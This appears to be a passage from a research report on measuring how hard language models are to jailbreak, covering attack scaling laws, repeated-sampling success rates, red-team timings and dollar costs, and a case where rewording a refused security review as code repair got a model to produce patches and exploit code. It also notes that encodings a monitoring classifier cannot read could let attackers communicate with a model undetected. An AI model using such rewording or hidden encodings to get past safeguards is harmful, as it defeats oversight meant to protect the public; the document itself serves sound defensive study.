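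An engineer would call an attack string at the beginning of a prompt a variant of one at the end, since the same search program produces both. But if we group attacks by the repair that stops them, the string at the beginning belongs to a new family, because the existing repair failed to stop it. ASCoT's method of training on combined skills is one attempt to cover more of these gaps in advance.

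### Whether attack or defence gains more from computing power

Howe and colleagues also measured how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate on a single input, and how that amount grows as the developer does more adversarial training. The results roughly follow

attack computation needed = c × (training computation)<sup>s</sup>

where c and s depend on the model and the task. For every model size they studied, s was below 1. If s were 0.5, for example, a developer who did 100 times as much adversarial training would make the attack only ten times as expensive. So if both sides double their spending, the attacker comes out ahead. The exponent was even less favourable to the developer when the attack differed from the one used in training.

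This result is less bad for developers than it sounds, because the exponent describes only how fast the required computation grows. An attack can still need more computation than the attacker has at every point on the curve. Adversarial training can also take little computation in absolute terms. For spam classifiers, adversarial training that used 0.001% of the computation spent on the model's original training cut the success rate of one attack from 50% to under 10%.

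The developer also spends compute on training only once, while the attacker in this experiment spends it again for every input. Someone with 1,000 harmful requests would need 1,000 times the measured amount, unless one string worked on most of them. Universal jailbreaks therefore matter a lot to this comparison. The attackers in the experiment could also run their search directly on the model, and the suffix search needs the model's weights, which a company can keep private.

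Finally, the curves for larger models lie higher, so attacking a larger model takes more computation for the same relative amount of training. If that continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computation than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this as a possibility. It is a long extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion weights, most of them doing simple classification.

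### Attackers who are more or less capable than the target

An attacker's strength depends on skill as well as computing power. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) examined skill by having language models write jailbreaks against each other, much as human red-teamers would. The first version covered more than 500 attacker-target pairs, and the total later passed 600.

The paper measures capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Write a for the attacker's score, t for the target's and r for the attack success rate. The fitted relationship is

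ln(r/(1 − r)) = k × gap + b, where gap = ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(t/(1 − t))

with k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. Plotted against the gap, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. It is close to 0% when the target is far more capable than the attacker, close to 100% in the opposite case, and changes fastest in between.

The formula is easier to use with odds. An exam score of 80% means four right answers for every wrong one, or odds of 4. Taking exponentials of both sides gives

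odds of a successful attack = 0.45 × (attacker's exam odds ÷ target's exam odds)<sup>1.73</sup>

The paper gives a human attacker a score of 89.8%, or odds of 8.8. A target that scores 80% has odds of 4, so the ratio of the attacker's odds to the target's is 2.2. At that ratio, the odds of success are about 1.8, and the attack works 64% of the time. If people stay at 89.8% while models improve, their success rate should fall quickly, which is why the forecast is that human red-teamers will become ineffective.

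But AI attackers can improve along with their targets. The table compares the human with an AI attacker whose exam odds are always half the target's.

| Target's score | Success rate of a human fixed at 89.8% | Score of the AI attacker | Success rate of the AI attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 67% | 12% |
| 90% | 30% | 82% | 12% |
| 95% | 11% | 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 98% | 12% |

The formula depends only on the capability gap between attacker and target, so an attacker who stays the same distance behind does equally well against every generation of models. An attacker who kept level with the target would succeed 31% of the time. The forecast of declining success therefore applies to a person working alone, whose capability is fixed, but not to someone who can use a model nearly as capable as the target.

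Even for people working alone, the forecast depends heavily on the score assigned to them. An exam in academic subjects may be a poor measure of how well somebody manipulates a chatbot. If an expert jailbreaker's skill corresponded to a score of 97%, the formula would predict a 53% success rate against a target at 95%, rather than the 11% in the table. The forecast is also sensitive near the top of the scale, where four points on the exam separate 11% from 0.7%, so a few faulty questions could change it a great deal.

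Targets also differ in ways that the exam doesn't measure. In the paper's separate fits for each target, b ranges from about −4 to about +3. When attacker and target are equally capable, those values correspond to attack success rates of 2% and 95%. At the overall slope, a difference that large is equivalent to raising a target's exam score from 50% to 98%. Developers' choices about safety training could plausibly account for much of the difference, which would also help explain why capability and robustness are only weakly linked in competition data.

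So the capability gap predicts reasonably well which attackers will do better against a particular model, but it is much less reliable for predicting whether next year's model will be safer than this year's.

### Why one attempt is not enough

Many benchmarks try an attack only once per request, but real attackers can retry. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal one time and an answer the next. The chance that every attempt fails shrinks with each retry, as in the earlier calculation for failed searches. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. Over 90 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 60%, although the model is no weaker.

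They also tested repeated attempts without any jailbreak. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, refused all 50 harmful requests when asked once. They then sent each request 100 times with the wording unchanged and the randomness at a common default setting. An AI judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge scores all 100 answers to each request and wrongly marks one harmless answer in 145 as harmful. If its errors are independent, it will report a success for about half of the requests even if the model never gives a harmful answer. A cruder check, which counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, reported success on all 50 requests, although some of the answers were incoherent or off topic.

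Judges' results can differ just as much for ordinary jailbreaks. For attacks that translate a request into a rarely used language, the success rate was 96% by the phrase check and 2.7% by the AI judge. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the responses and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

The number of attempts can change which attack looks best. On one model, an attack that rewrites requests had a success rate 32 percentage points higher than one that uses a fictional scenario. When each attack was allowed up to five answers, which gave the rewriting attack fewer searches and the fictional one more answers, the rewriting attack's rate was 50 points lower. A published success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts and the method of judging.

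### How success grows with the number of attempts

The step from 1% to 60% assumes that every request is equally hard. In practice, some succeed on the first attempt, while others keep failing over many attempts. *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) examines this variation with methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Topol sent 60 harmful prompts to three small open models, repeating each prompt until it worked, up to ten times. The survival rate is the share of prompts that have not yet succeeded, and the hazard is the chance that a surviving prompt succeeds on the next attempt.

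Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini was the weakest, with a survival rate of 57% after five attempts and 48% after ten. This means 26 prompts succeeded in the first five attempts and only five more in the next five. After ten attempts, Llama 3.2 had a survival rate of 90% and Qwen 3 had 93%. Topol describes the hazards for Llama and Qwen as largely constant, but there were only six successes for Llama and four for Qwen, too few to tell much about the shape of either curve.

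The hazard for Phi-3 Mini probably falls because the easy prompts succeed early and drop out, which leaves a harder set for later attempts. The model itself probably doesn't change, since the study treats each attempt as a separate single-message attack. Topol suggests instead that the model's guardrails weaken during the early attempts, and that closer monitoring or resetting the conversation at that stage might help, but a reset would not change which prompts are left.

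Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, turn the same idea into a law for large numbers of attempts. Let u be the chance that one answer to a particular request is harmful. The request survives k attempts with probability (1 − u)<sup>k</sup>, or about e<sup>−ku</sup> when u is small. After k attempts, most requests with u well above 1/k have therefore given way, and most of those with u well below 1/k have survived. Now assume that the share of requests with u below some small value ε is about c × ε<sup>ν</sup>. Averaging over all requests gives

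share unbroken after k attempts ≈ c × Γ(ν + 1) × k<sup>−ν</sup>

where Γ(ν + 1) is a constant close to 1 if ν is between 0 and 1. This is polynomial decline, and it is slow. If ν is 0.5, an attacker needs 100 times as many attempts to cut the unbroken share to a tenth.

The result depends on some requests being almost perfectly safe, and a strong attack may leave none. If every request has some minimum chance of a harmful answer, described by a number μ, the formula gains a factor of e<sup>−μk</sup> and the decline becomes exponential. With μ = 0.01, that factor alone divides the unbroken share by about 22,000 after 1,000 attempts. Halder and colleagues observed polynomial decline without an attack, and a much faster decline when they used strong attacks on a small Llama model. For a stronger GPT model, the decline stayed close to polynomial even under attack.

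In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both halves of the law. Biroli made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful requests, adding different random noise to the prompt each time. The exponent ν rose from 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred, rather than settling at a fixed value. The exponential phase may also result from the short list of test requests. Once every request except the hardest has succeeded, the curve depends only on that request. If its chance of success per attempt is fixed, the chance that it has failed every time declines exponentially with the number of attempts. On a longer list, the exponential phase would start later.

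This is a serious objection to reading an exponential curve as proof that an attack leaves no safe requests. It doesn't refute the mathematics of Halder and colleagues, which describes what would happen if there were a minimum chance. A benchmark of a few hundred requests may be too small to show whether that minimum exists.

Biroli's alternative model has five parameters and was fitted to results from at most 100 attempts. It predicted the unbroken share at up to 10,000 attempts on two Qwen models to within a factor of about 1.2, while an earlier method was off by a factor of 1.7 to 2. This is a good result for random-noise attacks, where attempts don't build on each other, but Biroli notes that the model does not cover attacks that refine a prompt step by step. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that the earlier method failed on a different kind of attack. That attack succeeded on nearly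 every attempt for some requests and hardly ever for many others, so a single smooth curve could not fit both groups. The paper draws no conclusion beyond 100 attempts.

Here too the numbers depend on the judge. One automated judge in Biroli's study flagged 4.4% of answers as harmful, and a stricter one flagged 0.3% of the same answers. People who checked a sample agreed with only 14% of the lenient judge's flags and 79% of the strict judge's. Under stricter labels, as many as 43 of the 400 requests never produced a harmful answer despite repeated attempts.

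Repeated sampling also helps attackers less with the most dangerous uses, because a novice who can't check the answers can discard refusals but can't spot plausible mistakes.

### When attackers need a new method

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compared four types of attack and found that success rises with the attacker's computing power and then levels off. If a method's success rate levels off below 100%, the attacker has to change the method to succeed more often, and these changes produce new families and new combinations.

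Changing the attack method has worked well against published defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve of them, with success rates above 90% against most. AI agents can now do some of this work. Those in *Claudini* progressed mostly by recombining known methods and only rarely through a new idea.

### What a forecast should depend on

These experiments suggest a way to break down the discovery rate. The expected number of successes that come from new families in a year is

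number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × share of successes that use a new family

In the earlier example of 2,000 attempts, that comes to six. It would still be six if the developer cut the success rate from 10% to 1% while attackers made ten times as many attempts and the share of new families stayed at 3%.

Forecasters of robustness should therefore specify how much the developer spends on defence, which attacks the training covered, how capable the attackers are compared with the target, and how many attempts they can make. Training coverage belongs on this list because the developer's spending matters most for attacks that resemble the ones in training. The attackers' capability includes that of any AI system they can use. Automation will probably raise both their capability and their number of attempts.

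Developers can partly control the number of attempts. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time and the developer bans an account after ten tries. Each account then gives the attacker a 9.6% chance of success, and nine accounts give about a 60% chance. The ban lowers the forecast chance of success for attackers who can't easily open new accounts, though the model itself is as vulnerable as before.

None of these experiments provides estimates that apply directly to a commercial system. Most of the models were small and open, the attacks usually targeted one request at a time, and no attacker risked being banned. The experiments are better evidence of which quantities affect robustness, and in which direction, than of how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

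## Red-teaming of deployed models, measured in hours and dollars

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, works with AI companies to time how long its experts take to find universal jailbreaks in commercial systems. The companies use the results to repair their safeguards. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), its testers have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tried. The jailbreaks drew out forbidden information almost as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give. This is good evidence for the existence claim. The times, which vary a great deal, bear on the cost claim.

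| Comparison | Easier target | Harder target |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from two providers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| A model with public weights against a well-defended private one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

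### What the forty-fold rise measures

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls the difference in the table's first row a roughly 40-fold improvement. But the two times measure different things. The tester broke the first model with a vulnerability that was already public, so the 10 minutes cover finding and applying a known attack. The second model, which took seven hours, required a new and more complex attack, which also worked slightly less often (89% of requests, compared with 98%). If the first developer had blocked the public attack, the tester might have needed hours there too. Anyone who obtained the new attack could probably use it on an unpatched model in minutes.

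Each search time is also a single measurement. If search times vary like the wait for a random event, with many short waits and a few very long ones, then a 42-fold difference between two measurements is compatible, at 95% confidence, with the second model being anywhere from 1.1 to about 1,600 times as hard to break as the first. The second model was very likely harder to break, but how much harder is very uncertain. The Institute also picked this pair to illustrate progress, and it reports much less progress outside biology.

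The attackers also changed between the two tests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the Institute, Davies (2025) calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. If the testers had improved by the second test, they would have needed more than seven hours with their earlier skills, so the safeguards improved more than the times suggest. Timings also go out of date as attacks improve. A model that took seven hours to break in 2025 may take less in 2026 even if it hasn't changed. Davies expects attacks to keep growing more complex and thinks developers are a long way from stopping dedicated adversaries.

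### Investment matters more than capability

The UK AI Security Institute found that more capable models were slightly better on average at resisting attacks. It used data from a public competition, held with the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI agents, and compared each model's resistance to the attacks with its score on GPQA, a difficult science exam. The R² was 0.097, so differences in exam score account for about 10% of the variation in robustness.

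The competition covered many kinds of harmful request, so the weak link between capability and robustness might not hold for biology alone. The third row of the table is more direct evidence. The same model, with the same general capability, took 10 minutes to break on some requests and five hours on others. The Institute attributes such gaps to how much a company spends on building and testing defences, and to which requests it chooses to defend against. Biology may also be easier to defend than other areas, because fewer harmless users ask questions that resemble the dangerous ones.

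Extra capability in a model can even help an attacker. If the model can read and write an encoding that its monitoring classifier cannot decode, the attacker can use that encoding to exchange messages with the model undetected.

### Newer results from cybersecurity

In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with what it described as its strongest safeguards to date. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the Institute had found a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests after six hours of work. The jailbreak worked on every such request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the Institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

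For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Even at a dollar an hour, that would be $700,000 of computing. The Institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety report. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and fixed them, and the Institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. Some of the automated search may have come after the Institute's rounds, so the search didn't necessarily fail, but the results do show that a developer can spend heavily on looking for jailbreaks and still leave open some that experts can find within hours.

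GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Path to Astra* reports that it refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the older model. These rates cover only attacks that OpenAI has already collected, so they cannot be converted into the time an expert would need to find a new one.

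### Thousands of hours from a crowd

Anthropic has measured red-teaming effort by offering outsiders prize money to break its Constitutional Classifiers and adding up the hours they spent. In the first trial, described by Sharma and colleagues, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months looking for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None succeeded, but the prototype refused so many harmless requests and cost so much to run that Anthropic could not have sold it.

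In February 2025 the company put a later version online for a week, and 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on eight questions. Four got through all eight, one with a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues then tested the successor system over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability, but no attack got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

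The table adds a limit calculated in the same way as the rule of three. The calculation assumes that discoveries occur randomly at a constant rate per hour.

| Test | Estimated hours | Universal jailbreaks | Average hours per discovery, lower limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 3,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Public demonstration | 3,700 | 1 | 780 |
| Successor | 1,700 | 0 | 570 |

The successor is probably the best of the three systems, but it has the lowest limit because people spent the least time attacking it. A short test that finds nothing supports only a weak claim about cost, however good the defence is.

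The totals also combine short efforts by many people. In the first trial, 183 people failed after an average of 16 hours each, or about two working days, and in the demonstration the average was 11 hours. One expert who spent the first trial's total of 3,000 hours, about a year and a half of work, might still succeed, because an expert learns from each failure and the hundredth hour is likely to be more productive than the first. Davies says his team also attacked Anthropic's classifiers and found a number of weaknesses, which it then helped to fix.

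These tests are more informative when reported with the burden on ordinary users, since a system that refuses everything would survive any number of hours. Anthropic's revised prototype reduced the added refusals to 0.38 percentage points of normal traffic and added 23.7% to computation. The successor refuses 0.05% of normal traffic and adds about 1% to computation, mainly because a lightweight check of the model's internal activity screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In image recognition, greater robustness has usually reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures, but Anthropic substantially reduced the burden on harmless users and red-teamers still found no universal jailbreak.

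### Prices on a leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard expresses robustness in dollars. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested models with variants built from their 67 primitives. They drew 1,000 variants at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. Both sets were spread evenly over the 23 primitives that can carry a harmful request on their own.

The team used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). To save money, they first tried each variant on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than four. They tried the remaining variants on 24 more requests, then ran any that worked on at least half of those 24 on the full 72. A variant that worked on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

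| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Expertise raised the share of variants that worked from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. Someone with this red-teamer's experience would therefore need one or two tries against Grok and about two against Gemini.

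The expert did not find different weak points, however. Across the ten pairs of model and domain for Grok and Gemini, the success rates of the random and expert variants had a rank correlation of 0.93, so both tended to succeed most often in the same domains. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise improves attacks on known weaknesses, which is consistent with the public record, where recombination is common. But both sets of variants came from the same 67 primitives, so neither could have revealed a new mechanism, and two quite different techniques could succeed in the same domains.

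The leaderboard gives further evidence that defences depend on what developers choose to protect. Expert variants included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3.

The zeros for the two strongest models are a real achievement, and they come from FAR.AI, which has not historically been optimistic about such defences. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, introduces FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, as "until recently fairly bearish" about defences against misuse.

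### Working through the cost formula

The $58 and $278 are simply the money that FAR.AI spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also offer a more elaborate estimate, for an attacker who needs only one. This attacker takes variants from the pool in random order, tries each on eight requests, and runs a longer test on any that work on at least four. The search ends with the first variant that passes both. The expected cost in one domain is

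c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × V/W × R

Here c is the price of one attempt, s is the share of variants that pass the first screen, V is the number of variants in the pool, and W is the number expected to pass both tests. R corrects for near-duplicates.

The longer test uses 103 requests, the fewest that keep the attacker's chance of accepting a variant with a true success rate of 75% to at most 5%, while giving at least an 80% chance of accepting one with a rate of 85%. The screen saves most of the expense of the longer test. A variant that works on 20% of requests has only a 6% chance of passing the screen, compared with 99% for one that works on 80%.

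Suppose the pool has 1,000 variants, of which ten are universal jailbreaks that are certain to pass both tests. Each attempt costs 10 cents, and 5% of all variants pass the screen. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95, or 12.75, attempts per variant, which costs about $1.28. The expected cost per universal jailbreak is therefore about $128 before the correction for near-duplicates.

For that correction, the team measures the overlap between two variants by dividing the number of primitives they share by the number that appear in either (after ignoring any that every variant contains). If n variants work equally well and each pair has the same overlap ρ, then

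R = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

If ten working variants have no overlap, R is 1 and the cost stays at $128. If their overlap is 0.5, R is 5.5 and the cost rises to about $700. If all ten use exactly the same primitives, R is 10.

The reason for this correction is that ten versions of one trick expose a model less than ten separate tricks do. The correction helps estimate how many separate weaknesses a search has found, but it doesn't change the attacker's cost of a first success. If ten variants in a thousand work, a random search takes about 100 tries to find one, whether or not the ten resemble each other. With R at 5.5, ten jailbreaks count as about 1.8 distinct ones, which is closer to the number of repairs the developer needs to make.

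The two ways of calculating cost can give different weakest domains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, lists cyber as Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at $24 per universal jailbreak. Under the formula, cyber costs $206 and is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke, while chemical is the cheapest at $102. One possible reason is that Grok's cyber jailbreaks resemble each other more, which raises R. Grok is still cheaper to break than Gemini under the formula in every domain where both broke.

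### What "more than $14,200" means

When no variant works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues set W to 3, following the rule of three. In a pool of 1,000 variants, that is a success rate of 0.3%. They write that if a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident that finding it will cost an attacker at least $14,200.

The calculation supports only a weaker claim about the average cost. At a success rate of 0.3%, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.997<sup>n</sup>, which reaches 5% after 17 tries and 50% after about 230. If 330 tries cost $14,200, then 17 cost roughly $700. So if a hundred people each spent $700, about five of them would find a universal jailbreak, even though the average cost of finding one equaled the published limit.

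The limit is also compatible with over 300,000 jailbreaks, which is 0.3% of the more than 100 million variants the primitives allow. A developer would need a much larger sample to rule out most of them.

The limit is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in all five domains, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. This is odd because, by the formula, the limit should rise with the price of an attempt, which depends on what each company charges and how long the model's answers are. The limit is also the same for an attacker who skips the screen and runs all 103 attempts on every variant, even though skipping the screen made the search about five to eleven times as expensive in the domains where Grok and Gemini broke.

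Timm and colleagues do not explain the shared figure. Perhaps they calculated one limit, using a single price and the full test, and applied it to every case without a success. If so, it is too high for an attacker who screens. On a model where almost nothing passes the screen, that attacker makes eight attempts per variant, about a thirteenth as many as in the full test, which would put the limit near $1,100. The strongest models would still rank first, but the limit would be only about twice the $581 that the formula gives for Gemini's most expensive domain.

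FAR.AI warns that its prices are for an attacker who already has its toolkit, so they leave out the cost of building one. The prices are most useful for comparing models.

### Jailbreaks that the test would miss

An automated grader, which uses a small OpenAI model to make three separate checks, decided which answers counted as successes. When FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand, they found that the grader missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers. This makes the 75% threshold much stricter than it looks. If the errors fell evenly on all requests,

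measured success rate = 0.764 × true rate + 0.023 × (1 − true rate)

and a variant would need a true success rate of 98% to score 75%.

The random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models. Grader error is probably not the main reason, although the grader missed a third of real jailbreaks in biology. If those errors were evenly distributed, a variant that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, too low to qualify. But ten expert variants did qualify in biology against Grok 4.3, so the errors can't be even. All four companies' systems also blocked at least 80% of the test's biology requests before the model generated an answer. The counts for Grok and Gemini are still likely to be too low.

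Grader error is a less plausible explanation for the zeros in the other domains. People reviewed 200 randomly chosen answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models that were also rarely jailbroken, and found no real jailbreaks.

A bigger gap is that Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Running such a search for every variant and request would have cost too much, but they acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The $14,200 limit applies to those models, where it is therefore least likely to describe what a serious attacker would do.

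FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 with any of its 1,500 variants, while the Institute found one for cyber requests in six hours. At $200 an hour for an expert, that would cost $1,200. OpenAI updated its safeguards between the two tests, so the groups did not test quite the same system. Claude Fable 5 also withstood testing in July, although Anthropic had already suspended it once after a jailbreak came to light within days of its release.

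### What effort adds to a count of families

Measures of effort can distinguish between models that have the same count of new jailbreak families. FAR.AI's tests produced 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and none for Claude Fable 5. All the variants came from a fixed list of techniques, so neither result added to the number of known families.

The number of known jailbreak families can rise because defences have improved. The Institute broke its first model with a public attack, which added no new family to the record. Six months later, its testers had to develop a novel attack to break the better-defended model. If that attack used a new mechanism, it added a family to the count. Somebody who tracked only the count would see one more failure, but not that the attack took more time.

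Estimates in hours and dollars apply only to attackers who resemble the testers. Few people have done this work, and one person's choices produced all 500 of the leaderboard's expert variants. A high average time to find a jailbreak also offers little protection against many attackers. If the average is 1,000 hours, one person who spends 20 hours will almost certainly fail, but 500 people who each spend 20 hours will find about ten jailbreaks. In Anthropic's week-long public demonstration, one of the 339 participants succeeded, although most of them can't have had much chance individually.

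Test conditions can distort the figures in either direction. The Institute works with developers, so its staff presumably don't have to worry about losing their accounts, and they may know more about the safeguards than a criminal would. Both advantages would make their times shorter than an outsider's. The Institute expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. But a criminal group could spend months on one model, which no published test has done.

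Most of the published times also come from biology, the domain that developers defend best. One model withstood five hours of attack there, but the same team got past its other safeguards in 10 minutes, so the biology time is not evidence that the model is robust in other domains.

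## Claude Fable 5: a jailbreak found days after release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government restricted access to the model after learning of a jailbreak, and Anthropic took it offline for almost three weeks.

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but different safeguards. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

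### What testers had found before the release

In its launch post, Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours attacking the classifiers for bounties without finding a universal jailbreak. By the same calculation as for the earlier red-teaming trials, the average effort per discovery was at least about 330 hours, with 95% confidence, which is a low bound for a popular product that many people may attack at once.

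In another test, one outside partner sent single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 never complied. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that had 400 turns to complete a task and could rewind the conversation whenever a safeguard blocked it. Fable 5 resisted this attacker better than earlier models did. Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on complex, realistic tasks, which suggests that the attacker sometimes succeeded on simple ones.

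Anthropic disclosed at launch that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in only a brief period of initial testing. Anthropic's stated goal was to make universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

### From Amazon's finding to the suspension

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 in its first days. According to *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026), the model refused to do a security review of software with known vulnerabilities, but it produced patches when the researchers presented the same job as ordinary repair work. They then turned its output into scripts that test the patches, which a reviewer quoted by Willison (2026) called "a multistep and manual process". A model has to find a flaw to fix it, so an attacker could use the same approach to look for weaknesses.

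Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it on 11 June with White House officials, who sent him to the Treasury secretary. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. A letter then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without government approval. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

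Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026).

The government seems to have had other worries. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, lists concern about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The order is therefore poor evidence of how serious the jailbreak was.

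### The dispute over what the jailbreak unlocked

Anthropic replied the same evening with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which describes the jailbreak as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor, already known and discoverable by other public models. The company argued that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases in the industry.

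Anthropic's later tests gave this reply some support. Anthropic found that three less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same.

This comparison shows that the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker little extra help, but it is weaker evidence about the technique. Amazon's researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws, and if those flaws are easy to find, the test can't distinguish a strong model from a weak one. A better test would apply the technique to software with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find, and check whether Fable 5 finds them. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but the comparison it published covers only the flaws in the report.

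Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report, went further than the company. She argued that the behaviour did not bypass the safeguards, and that defenders most need AI to find, fix and test flaws. Kahn reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They accepted that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but denied that they are uniquely good at it. Many signatories work in defence and would like access to the best tools, but their work also makes them well placed to judge what other models can do.

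In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) took the less forgiving view that the guardrails against cyberattacks had failed "within days". There is a reasonable argument for this view even if the outputs were harmless, because Fable 5 refused a task and then did much of the same work when the researchers reworded the request. Officials could fairly wonder whether rewording would also work for a more harmful task.

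Anthropic responds that it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably innocent. Because of this "safety margin", a jailbreak can get past a classifier without reaching anything dangerous, and the company says this is true of every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June. That description fits the search for simple flaws better than it fits the exploit code, because Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block. But a script that checks whether a patch works may do much the same thing as a simple exploit, so the two are hard to distinguish.

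### The repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

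Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the problem, and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defenders. She was right that defenders would be affected, since the new classifier also blocks more innocent coding requests. The 99% figure does not settle whether she was right about the fix, because it measures success against only one reported technique. Someone who finds another harmless-sounding way to ask for the same work might still get through.

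The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as basing the decision on "diversion risks", the export-control term for the risk of a product reaching the wrong hands. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that in a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

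### How severe is a jailbreak?

Anthropic and the government had disagreed about severity without a common way to measure it. Anthropic then drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes.
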